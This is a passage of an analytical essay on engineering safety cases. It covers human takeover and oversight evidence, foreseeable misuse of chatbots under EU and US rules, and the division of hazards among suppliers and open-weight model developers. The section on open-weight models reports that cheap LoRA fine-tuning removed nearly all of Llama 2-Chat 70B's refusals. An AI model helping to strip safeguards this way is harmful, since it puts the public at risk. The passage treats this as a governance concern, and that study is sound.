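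Work on response times has been slow. In February 2021 the FAA was only starting a literature review on how fast pilots respond to alerts (FAA, 2021). It later set a target of the end of 2025 for revised guidance, according to Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*. In December 2025 the manufacturers' group GAMA was still proposing ways to choose test pilots, because existing guidance lacked criteria for who counts as representative (*Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests*, 2025).

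The MAX was a modified 737, so it also matters which parts of a modified aircraft have to meet current rules. FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Extension Charter* (2026) gave an advisory committee until July 2026 to work on this, including how to assess a change's effects on the whole aircraft and its crew. Congress has required new MAX aircraft to have better angle sensing and a way to shut off stall and overspeed alerts, starting one year after the FAA approves the 737-10 model (FAA, 2025).

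### Experiments on taking over and keeping watch

Drivers also take longer to resume control than a single standard figure suggests. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control at 70 miles per hour when there was no emergency. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of about 4.6 seconds for drivers who were only watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who were reading. Safety depends more on the slowest drivers than on the median, and a sample of 26 is too small to estimate reliably how long the slowest 1 in 100 would take.

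A short warning can make people respond quickly but badly. In *"Take over!"*, Gold and colleagues (2013) warned simulator drivers either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds decided sooner, but their manoeuvres were generally worse. The shorter warning would score better on a test that measures only how soon a driver touches the wheel.

Other experiments test whether people supervising automation notice its failures without being asked. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 24 people carry out simulated flight tasks while an automated system watched the engine gauges. The system occasionally missed a fault. People caught about 82 per cent of these misses when the system's reliability varied, but only about 33 per cent when it was constant. In a second experiment, people whose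 only task was monitoring performed far better. People therefore supervise reliable automation poorly when they have other work to do, which is how most people use automation.

Making drivers look at the road does not ensure that they will intervene in time. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had drivers supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. Then the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the automation would not avoid. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object even though they were looking at it. Some had their hands on the wheel, but they expected the car to deal with it. The recovery rate was 72 per cent, close to the pessimistic figure in the calculation above. One staged event cannot establish a rate for all roads, but this result is strong evidence against assuming 99 per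 cent without a test. It also shows that a carmaker cannot establish that drivers are ready to intervene by monitoring only their eyes and hands.

### Human oversight of AI systems

Developers and regulators often count human review as a safeguard against AI errors. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system produces. For some uses of remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

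Article 14 lists the right abilities but doesn't specify what fraction of errors reviewers should catch. Confirmation by two people could also give much less protection than it appears to if both see the same persuasive match. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight such policies require. He proposed that agencies show evidence that oversight works before they rely on it.

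Knowing about automation bias doesn't prevent it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult a chatbot's advice, which for one group contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. That group scored about 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 85 per cent for the group with sound advice. Some doctors spotted the errors, but the training evidently hadn't made the doctors a dependable barrier against them.

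The review procedure can also make people more likely to accept errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a labelling task. Requiring some of them to correct the errors they flagged made them less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave reasoning puzzles to more than 1,300 people, many of whom could consult an AI assistant that was sometimes made to give wrong answers. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about four times in five. A safety case that assumed such people would catch 99 per cent of errors would understate the misses by a factor of about 80. The participants were not professional reviewers, and mistakes had little consequence for them. When they were paid for correct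 answers and given immediate feedback, this led them to reject more of the assistant's wrong answers.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with many steps, make a reviewer's job even harder. Suppose an agent asks someone to approve 500 actions a day and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. The reviewer would see a harmful action once every two days on average. If each action takes a minute to check properly, checking them all would take more than eight hours a day. Nobody could tell from the approval records whether the reviewer had understood the actions they authorised.

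### When the credit is justified

The FAA allows credit for a crew's action if the crew can perform it without exceptional skill or strength and without endangering their other safety tasks. Its guidance also covers response time, information and complexity. The 737 MAX shows why training and representative tests should be considered too. Before the first crash, Boeing had not told airline pilots that MCAS existed, and its tests did not include the alerts pilots would face.

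Designers can give operators enough time by automating the first part of the emergency response. Safety cases for British nuclear plants normally rely on automatic protection for about 30 minutes after a fault, and count on action in the control room only after that. Operators can use that half hour to diagnose the fault and check one another's work. A safety case still needs evidence that they will act in time, since half of the Halden crews were too slow when the signals were misleading, even though they had many minutes to respond.

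Airline pilots get much less time when an engine fails during take-off, but credit for their correct response has far better support than a printed instruction could provide. The aircraft swings noticeably to one side. The response is short, and pilots practise it in simulators at regular checks, where an examiner assesses them. Designers also leave room for human delay, because the aircraft must be able to climb on its remaining engine power.

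Airport screeners, like AI reviewers, look for rare problems, since almost every bag is harmless. Many X-ray machines insert false images of weapons into real scans and record whether the screener notices them. This keeps screeners alert and measures their detection rate under normal working conditions. Companies that rely on human review of AI could likewise plant known errors among real outputs, using the reviewers, deadlines and workload they will have in service. The planted errors need to be as subtle as the real ones, or the measured rate will be too high.

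If reviewers catch 70 per cent of the planted errors, the company can take credit for a 70 per cent catch rate. Review at that rate still removes most of the harm, and the remaining 30 per cent stays in the safety case, where engineers can work on it.

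## Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Safety cases also assume that people will use a product for its intended purpose. The maker states that purpose and looks for hazards in that use. A ladder maker, for example, analyses slips and broken rungs. If a decorator lays the ladder across two trestles and walks along it, the rails bend in a way nobody designed them for, but the maker can reply that the ladder was meant for climbing.

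Most product safety rules accept only up to a point a maker's reply that a product wasn't meant to be used in a certain way. Decorators, for example, have long used ladders as planks, so a ladder maker could have expected it. This is called reasonably foreseeable misuse. It falls outside the intended purpose, but ordinary human behaviour makes it likely enough that the maker has to consider it.

American courts once disagreed about whether carmakers had to design for crashes. *Evans v. General Motors* (1966) concerned a man who died when another car hit the side of his Chevrolet, whose frame had no side rails. A federal appeals court held that collisions were not part of a car's intended purpose, even though General Motors could foresee them. Two years later, in *Larsen v. General Motors*, another appeals court held that carmakers must take reasonable care to limit injuries in crashes, because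 crashes are a foreseeable result of driving. Other courts followed *Larsen*, and in 1977 the court that had decided *Evans* overruled it.

### The wording in three regimes

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), or ISO 12100, makes specifying the limits of the machine part of the risk analysis. Intended use means use that follows the instructions. Foreseeable misuse is use the designer did not intend but which can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The standard's examples include carelessness, taking the easiest route through a task, and pressure to keep the machine running. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, from KAN, a German body that works on safety standards, explains that the analysis starts from the intended use and must then include foreseeable misuse. The draft revision of ISO 12100, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), keeps foreseeable misuse in the search for hazards.

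ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, defines misuse in almost the same words. It adds that misuse can be deliberate and can involve lay users as well as professionals. The EU Medical Device Regulation defines a device's intended purpose by its label, instructions, sales material and the manufacturer's clinical evaluation, so a manufacturer cannot state a narrow purpose in the instructions while advertising a wider one. Manufacturers must evaluate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, then eliminate or control them.

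The EU AI Act resembles the medical rules. Under Article 3, the intended purpose includes "the specific context and conditions of use", and the provider's sales material helps define it. Foreseeable misuse can also result from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. A chatbot's provider may therefore have to consider what happens when another company's AI agent sends the chatbot questions and acts on the answers without a person reading them.

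Article 9 sets out what the provider of a high-risk AI system must do about these risks:

1. Identify the known and foreseeable risks of using the system for its intended purpose.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate other risks that emerge from monitoring the system in use.
4. Adopt measures against the risks identified in step 1.

The better reading of the article is that providers must act on the misuse risks from step 2, although step 4 does not mention them. Read alone, step 4 would let a provider estimate and record a misuse risk and do nothing more. But a later paragraph calls for providers to reduce all the risks they have identified and evaluated, as far as technically feasible. Under Recital 65, part of the Act's introductory explanatory text, providers should also mitigate foreseeable misuse. The Medical Device Regulation makes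 the same duty much clearer.

Two other limits matter more in practice. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. According to the recital, measures against foreseeable misuse should not require specific additional training of the system, although the recital encourages providers to consider such training. This is a large concession, because training is one of the main ways to change how a chatbot answers.

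### A chatbot that people ask about symptoms

Suppose a company offers a general chatbot whose terms forbid medical use, but millions of people still ask it about chest pain, rashes and their children's fevers.

Evidence from real chatbots makes it easy to foresee that people will ask about symptoms. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a large sample of messages and found that 5.7 per cent concerned health, fitness, beauty or self-care. In January 2026 OpenAI reported that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used large language models had used one for mental health. None of these figures is limited to symptom questions, since people also ask about exercise and insurance bills. But if wrong answers seriously harmed one in 100,000 of those 40 million people,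 there would be 400 cases a day.

It is harder to say how often chatbots mislead people about symptoms. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios. Working alone, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People who used the same models named one in fewer than 35 per cent, and did no better than a control group using their normal sources, such as search engines. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Still, the company could not show that its chatbot was safe for patients by testing the model without patients using it.

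The result of applying the rules depends heavily on how the company advertises the chatbot:

| Rule | Terms ban medical use; advertising never mentions health | Same ban; advertising shows people asking about symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 12100, by analogy | Foreseeable misuse | Foreseeable misuse, since only the instructions define intended use |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Probably not a medical device, so outside the rules | Probably intended use of a medical device |
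| EU AI Act | Probably not high-risk if all the company's materials keep to the ban | Probably intended use, and high-risk |
| US device law | Outside device rules in practice | Possibly a device, depending on the claims and functions |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Foreseeable use, which counts in judging whether the product is defective | The same, and the public may expect more |

ISO 12100 does not apply to chatbots, but a machinery designer who applied its definitions to the same facts would put symptom questions on the hazard list. The designer would then try to make the product safer before resorting to a warning.

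The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to consider foreseeable misuse of a medical device, but a product does not become a medical device just because medical use is foreseeable. The EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly under the older rules in *Brain Products v. BioSemi* (2012), holding that equipment that records brain activity is a medical device only if its maker intends a medical purpose. So a company that states only a non-medical purpose in everything it publishes about a product can avoid all the regulation's duties, including the duty to consider misuse.

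The AI Act partly addresses this. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider that presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses will be "deemed" to intend them. A ban in the terms of service is not enough if the examples or advertising promote the banned use. A symptom question would then count as intended use, and the company would have to test the chatbot for it.

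But this rule has a gap for health. The European Commission explains in the same draft guidelines that a regulated product such as a medical device is high-risk only if product law requires a third party to assess it, and that the AI Act does not extend product law to new products. The chatbot would therefore have to qualify as a medical device first. The Act separately lists emergency patient triage as high-risk, which might cover a chatbot that tells people whether to call an ambulance. The guidelines will not bind the courts even when final.

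### What the FDA regulates

American law also defines a medical device by its intended use, which the FDA infers from a company's claims and conduct. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns that labelling, claims or functions suggesting clinical decision-making can trigger oversight even of low-risk software. But FDA rules do not treat a company as intending a new use of an authorised device solely because it knows that health professionals use the device that way.

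Congress has excluded some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must, among other things, advise health professionals rather than patients and let them check the basis of its recommendations themselves. The FDA revised its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. According to McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins*, the revision does not replace the agency's policies on software that advises patients or caregivers. A chatbot that answers patients therefore cannot rely on this exclusion.

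MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots were outside the FDA's purview. The agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer for device companies, told the site that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by sticking to administrative work.

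In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which changes no rules. The paper proposes judging risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting by itself, and by what would happen if someone relied on a wrong answer. A chatbot that wrongly reassured someone with chest pain would rate as high risk on the second measure. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA paper does not settle which generative AI functions are devices. The risk assessment would apply only to products that already meet the definition of a device.

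Commenters disagree about where to draw that line. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the FDA not to treat software outside the statutory definition as a device. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a charity for young adults with chronic illnesses, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. His position better fits the evidence on how people use chatbots, though the FDA might need new powers from Congress to adopt it. Covington estimates that formal policy could take months or years.

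### The AI Act's dates in December 2026

Providers do not yet have to comply with Article 9. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The change took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

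According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as hiring and credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

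The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and does not depend on a system's stated purpose. A provider breaks it by marketing a system that is intended to produce such material, or one that foreseeably and repeatably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for medical answers, though a bad answer would be harder to define.

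### Why general-purpose models strain the concept

Designers can list the uses of a ladder or an infusion pump in an afternoon. But the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI system by its "capability to serve a variety of purposes", so the intended purpose does not narrow the search for hazards. If a company identified 1,000 tasks, 50 kinds of user and 20 settings for its chatbot, it would have a million combinations to consider. At ten minutes each, this would take one analyst nearly 100 working years, and the model might change within the first year.

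Companies deal with this by publishing usage policies. An ordinary statement of purpose covers only the uses the maker has considered, whereas a usage policy permits every use it doesn't prohibit. If a company wants to claim that its chatbot is safe for all permitted uses, it must therefore also show that the chatbot is safe for every use it forgot to ban.

Bans are also hard to word. In October 2025 OpenAI's policy barred tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, unless a licensed professional was involved. In January 2026 the company launched ChatGPT Health, which invites people to connect their medical records and ask about them, and said that it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The policy and the product are consistent if explaining a blood test differs from giving medical advice, but telling a patient that her potassium is dangerously high comes close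 to diagnosing her.

The same problem arises with business users. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft bans the use of its Copilot assistant for screening job applications, but an employer uses it for that anyway. The employer could then become responsible as the provider of a high-risk system, but the applicants would face the same risk of unfair rejection whichever company was responsible.

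### Bans and disclaimers that users ignore

A ban on misuse reduces risk if people obey it or the company enforces it. If the company knows that people ignore the ban, a safety claim that relies on it rests on an assumption the company knows is false. The ban also makes it harder to call the misuse unforeseeable, because companies rarely forbid things they do not expect.

In November 2025, OpenAI cited its terms of use in its defence against a lawsuit over the suicide of a 16-year-old who had talked to ChatGPT about his plans. The company argued that misuse and unforeseeable use had contributed to his death. Its terms required parental consent for users under 18 and warned people not to treat the chatbot as their only source of truth. The consent rule suggests that the company expected teenagers to use the product, so it is weak evidence that such use was unforeseeable.

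Disclaimers sometimes work in court. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT gave a journalist a false statement that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the answer. Other users, such as someone alone at night with a sick child, may believe an answer despite reading the same warning.

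Users may also see no warning next to the answer. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found that about 26 per cent of answers to medical questions from 2022 language models contained a medical disclaimer, compared with less than 1 per cent from 2025 models. Constant warnings may have annoyed people without changing what they did, but a company that removes them from answers has less reason to rely on the same warning in its terms.

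The new EU Product Liability Directive further weakens disclaimers. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. People can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, which can include misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. A contract cannot exclude liability to an injured person and, according to the directive's recitals, warnings alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The 1985 directive, which still covers earlier products, also barred contractual exclusions but did not mention software.

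For chatbots, the largest doubt is whether a wrong answer counts as a product defect. The new directive's recitals exclude information as such. In *VI v. Krone* (2021), a newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The Court of Justice held, under the 1985 directive, that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

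A chatbot company could argue that its answers are information, like a newspaper's articles. The comparison is imperfect because a newspaper carries words that somebody else wrote, while the chatbot's software generates its answers. An American judge drew a similar distinction in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), letting product liability claims against a chatbot app proceed so far as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. The parties later agreed to settle, so the court never decided how far that distinction goes.

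### The makers' case

Makers have good reason to state a purpose, because no safety case can cover every use. The standards therefore limit the duty to *readily predictable* behaviour. Stating a purpose also lets buyers know what the maker has tested.

Users bear some responsibility too. Somebody who reads a clear warning, understands it and ignores it for no good reason has a weaker claim than somebody who never saw it. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault. Strict bans can also do harm. A chatbot that refused every health question would fail people who cannot reach a doctor, including some it would have told to go to hospital.

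These arguments justify limiting the analysis, but not leaving out the most common uses. A company that runs a chatbot can study what people ask it, rank the uses by how often they occur and how much harm a wrong answer could do, and work down the list. Questions about symptoms would be near the top. The company might then test the chatbot with patients, train it to recognise emergencies, and ban only the medical uses that the company can detect and block. It would run out of time far down the list, leaving the remaining uses unanalysed because they were rare or harmless rather than because the terms of service forbade them.

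## Passing hazards to suppliers, deployers and modifiers

A company that makes only part of a product can exclude a hazard by leaving it to whoever makes or runs the rest. The maker of a chip for power steering, for example, cannot know what a car will do if the chip fails, so its safety argument assumes that the car will switch the steering motor off. The argument is sound if the carmaker knows about this assumption and designs the car to match. Otherwise, neither company's safety case covers the hazard.

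### Parts designed for an unknown car

ISO 26262 starts from the hazards of a particular vehicle. This caused problems for component makers, according to Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context*, because they often did not know how a carmaker would use their parts or what else the parts would have to work with. The standard therefore lets them develop a "safety element out of context", a part for a vehicle that its maker has to imagine. The work has four steps:

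1. The supplier assumes a typical vehicle, its hazards and the level of rigour they call for.
2. It designs and tests the part to meet those assumed needs.
3. It writes a safety manual, which sets out what the vehicle must provide.
4. The integrator, who builds the part into a real vehicle, checks the supplier's assumptions against that vehicle. If one is false, somebody has to change the part, the vehicle or the argument.

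Engineers call the conditions in the safety manual "assumptions of use". Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) gives timing constraints and safety mechanisms elsewhere in the vehicle as examples, and separately lists assumptions about the part's environment, such as its electrical connections. The safety claim depends on all these assumptions. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, calls software "safe" only under the conditions in the software's safety manual. The chip maker Microchip tells integrators to fulfil every assumption of use in its manual.

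Suppose the steering chip detects its own faults within 10 milliseconds, and its supplier assumes in the manual that the car then switches off the motor within another 20. A wrong steering force becomes dangerous after 50 milliseconds, so the total of 30 leaves a margin of 20. If the carmaker chooses a relay that takes 60 milliseconds, the total is 70 and the driver may lose control, even though the chip meets its specification and the supplier's test reports are correct.

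The handover failed at the fourth step, which could have happened in several ways. The carmaker's engineers may never have accepted the condition, because nobody passed them the manual. They may have accepted it without timing the relay. Or they may have timed the relay, found it too slow, and had no faster one that would fit. In the first two cases, nobody knows there is a problem.

The more assumptions a manual contains, the more likely an integrator is to break one. If a manual contains 40 assumptions, and an integrator has an independent 99 per cent chance of meeting each one, the chance of meeting them all is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 per cent, so about one integrator in three would break at least one. The supplier rarely sees the finished cars, so it cannot easily find out which integrators have done so. Schneider, Brandstaetter and colleagues (2012), in *Safety Element out of Context*, complained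 that ambiguity in requirements based on assumptions makes it hard to allocate responsibility between the companies.

### Safety cases joined by contracts

McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, propose dividing a large safety case into modules and joining them with contracts, an idea from computer science. A contract pairs what a module guarantees (G) with what it assumes about everything else (A):

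if A holds, then G holds

Whoever assembles the modules must show that something else in the system guarantees each assumption in a module's contract. The steering chip's contract assumes that the motor stops within 20 milliseconds, so the carmaker needs a relay module that guarantees this. If the relay module guarantees only 60 milliseconds, engineers can see the mismatch before anybody builds a car. McGeorge and Glomsrud, who work for the Norwegian certification company DNV, want subject experts to be able to write modules without learning the formal method.

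Contracts can also be circular. Suppose the chip maker guarantees a temperature warning as long as the car keeps the chip cool, and the carmaker guarantees cooling whenever the chip gives a warning. If the chip overheats without a warning and the car does nothing, both companies have kept their contracts. Someone therefore has to trace each assumption back to a test result or a physical fact, not just to another company's assumption.

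### "Proven in use" in a different setting

A supplier may point to years of service without trouble instead of analysing a part afresh. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Proven In Use*, warn that this argument fails if the new setting differs from the old one in a way that affects safety. Like a safety manual, a service record applies only under certain conditions, but these may be unwritten. Even a thorough review can miss conditions that the designers never realised they were assuming.

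One example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4. On its first flight, in 1996, its horizontal speed built up about five times faster than Ariane 4's. A number in the navigation software grew too large for the space the programmers had allowed, the main and backup units both shut down, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. The software function that failed served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but engineers had left it in to avoid requalifying the unit.

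The official inquiry, under Jacques-Louis Lions, found that the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The supplier therefore had no requirement to test against the new trajectory, and the people who knew the trajectory relied on the unit's record. Koopman and colleagues see a similar danger in automated cars. A company may justify removing the human safety driver by citing a good record that the car built up while the driver was there to brake.

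### One hospital product and three companies' worth of assumptions

AI products usually combine the work of several organisations. Suppose that one company provides a language model, another builds it into a tool that drafts medication lists for patients leaving hospital, and a hospital deploys the tool. Their documents might divide five hazards like this:

| Hazard | Model provider | Application builder | Hospital | Who manages it |
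|---|---|---|---|---|
| The draft includes a drug the patient never took | Publishes error rates | Compares each listed drug with the patient's record | Has a pharmacist sign each list | Builder and hospital |
| The patient's record is out of date | Has no access to records | Shows the date of the last update | Goes through the list with the patient | Hospital |
| Staff use the tool for children, though tests covered only adults | Leaves the choice of users to builders | Blocks patients under 18 | Trains its staff | Builder |
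| The service goes down | Reports outages | Shows a warning on screen | Writes lists by hand | Hospital |
| A new version of the model leaves out drugs more often | Tells builders to test new versions in their own products | Tells hospitals to check every list | Relies on its suppliers to test their software | Nobody |

On paper, all three organisations have dealt with the last hazard by assigning it to someone else. The pharmacist's signature gives less protection than it seems to, because an omitted drug is harder to notice than a wrong one. The builder's automatic comparison doesn't catch omissions, since it checks only the drugs on the draft. If the hospital discharges 100 patients a day and the omission rate rises from 1 in 1,000 lists to 1 in 200, a list will have a drug missing every two days on average instead of every ten, and each omission may look like an ordinary slip.

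A hazard can also arise between products that all work as specified. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. One scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm if a patient deteriorates on the ward. The first vendor updates its system to make it more accurate for elderly patients. The scores then mean something slightly different, so the alarms may become less reliable although nobody has changed the alarm system. The first vendor had planned for such updates and probably owes no new assessment. The hospital is best placed to see both systems at once, but it may not know how either works.

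### Who is responsible under the EU AI Act

The AI Act gives duties to everyone in this chain. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to give documentation to companies that build on their models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documentation must cover the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, instructions for integration, and the type and origin of the training data. It must enable those companies to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, though providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

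For high-risk systems, Article 25 can transfer the provider's duties to someone else. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, includes the amendments of July 2026. A distributor, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on the system;
- makes a substantial modification and the system remains high-risk;
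- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

A hospital that set up a general chatbot to triage emergency patients would probably become the provider in this way. The chatbot company would no longer count as the provider of that particular system, but it would have to cooperate. Under the amended article, this includes providing technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes".

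The first provider has no duty to cooperate if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. The hospital would then have all of a provider's duties but no right under this rule to the information it needs to meet them. One can reasonably argue that a company that never offered a medical product should not have to support every customer who turns its system into one, and that the hospital ignored a clear restriction. But the chatbot company may already have a list of known failures that would protect patients, and sending it would take little effort. A narrower exception could excuse the company from giving technical access but still require it to hand over that list.

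Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to make written agreements with its suppliers about information and assistance. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) explains why this will often fail. The provider may have no contract with the company that made the underlying model, or may not know all its suppliers. A supplier may not know that it is one, for example when an AI agent decides during a task to use a web search service.

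Schnurr proposes that each company should deal with its direct suppliers, who would get what they need from their own suppliers. He would limit the duty to suppliers who have a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and let them rule out high-risk use unless their own conduct shows that they had accepted it. Passing requests along the chain is practical, since nobody can sign an agreement with an unknown company. The limit is more doubtful. It would leave the model provider with no direct duty to the hospital's software supplier in exactly the cases where information is hardest to get, and Schnurr concedes that the upstream duties need further guidance. (CERRE, the think tank that published the paper, received support or input for the series from members including Apple and Microsoft, which sell such components.)

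AI agents make it harder to say who changed a system's purpose. Schnurr imagines a general assistant with access to a company's records that starts doing high-risk work although nobody deployed it for that. Article 25 applies to a party that modified the intended purpose, and here there may be no such party. In May 2026 the European Commission was preparing separate guidelines on the article. The high-risk duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, so there is still time to settle the question.

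### The one-third rule for modifiers

Many companies fine-tune models by training them further on their own data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat such a company as the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The indicative threshold is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

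A modifier who cannot find out or estimate that figure uses a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ otherwise. New providers have to document only their modification, but if the original model had systemic risk, they also take on the duties to assess and reduce it. The European Commission (2025) justifies this by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. It expects few modifications to qualify at present.

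Computation is a poor measure of what a modification does to safety. Meta trained the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, on about 2 trillion word fragments. A standard approximation gives:

training computation ≈ 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.4 × 10²³ operations

A third of the computation used to train Llama 2 70B is 2.8 × 10²³ operations, which would take a graphics processor performing 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second about 30 years. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, removed nearly all of the model's refusals with a single processor and less than $200. They would not have become its provider on the computation test alone. But the test is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that removing a model's safeguards significantly changes its systemic risk.

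The same guidelines let a developer outside the EU exclude the whole European market. If the developer does so clearly and a European company still builds the model into a product, that company becomes the model's provider and would have to summarise the training data, which it has probably never seen.

### What the developer of an open-weight model can still claim

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, fix faults and cut off customers. If it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run and change a copy. The developer then relies on people it cannot identify to maintain every safeguard, and some of those people will want to remove the safeguards.

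Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can claim that "the model refuses dangerous requests" only for unmodified copies. It can still report how the released files behaved in its tests. A stronger claim is that the model could not do much harm of a given kind even without its safeguards. To support this, the developer has to remove the safeguards itself and train the model to be as harmful as possible. OpenAI did this for biology and cybersecurity before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Such a claim covers only the methods that the testers tried, and later modifiers may have better ones.

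Developers also rely on use policies. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) doubt that many of these are enforceable. They examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found that 61.4 per cent had permissive open-source licences. Licences such as Apache 2.0 grant rights too broad to allow restrictions on use. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but neither the licence nor the documentation on Hugging Face mentions it, so people who download the models may never learn of it. American courts are generally sceptical of terms that a user could reach only through a link.

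Chae and colleagues call for standard safety documents, standard use policies, and licences written for open-weight models. These would inform downloaders of the restrictions and strengthen developers' legal position. Chae and colleagues recognise that developers still could not see what anyone does with a copy. The sites that host models might help with this, but CERRE (2025) notes that the AI Act barely addresses them.

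The Act also exempts some open models from the duty to give builders documentation, if the licence is free and open and the model has no systemic risk. Article 25 still requires a written agreement when somebody uses one of these models in a high-risk system. It is hard to see how a developer would sign one with an unknown person who has downloaded the model.

### What developers tell the people who build on their models

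Nearly all of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined had a model card, a document describing the model. About 75 per cent of the models had safety-specific fields and 21 per cent had a use policy. Many of the safety fields contained only a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", with no account of how the developer had tested it or what made it fail. The builder of the medication tool could not act on such a warning. More popular models were no better documented.

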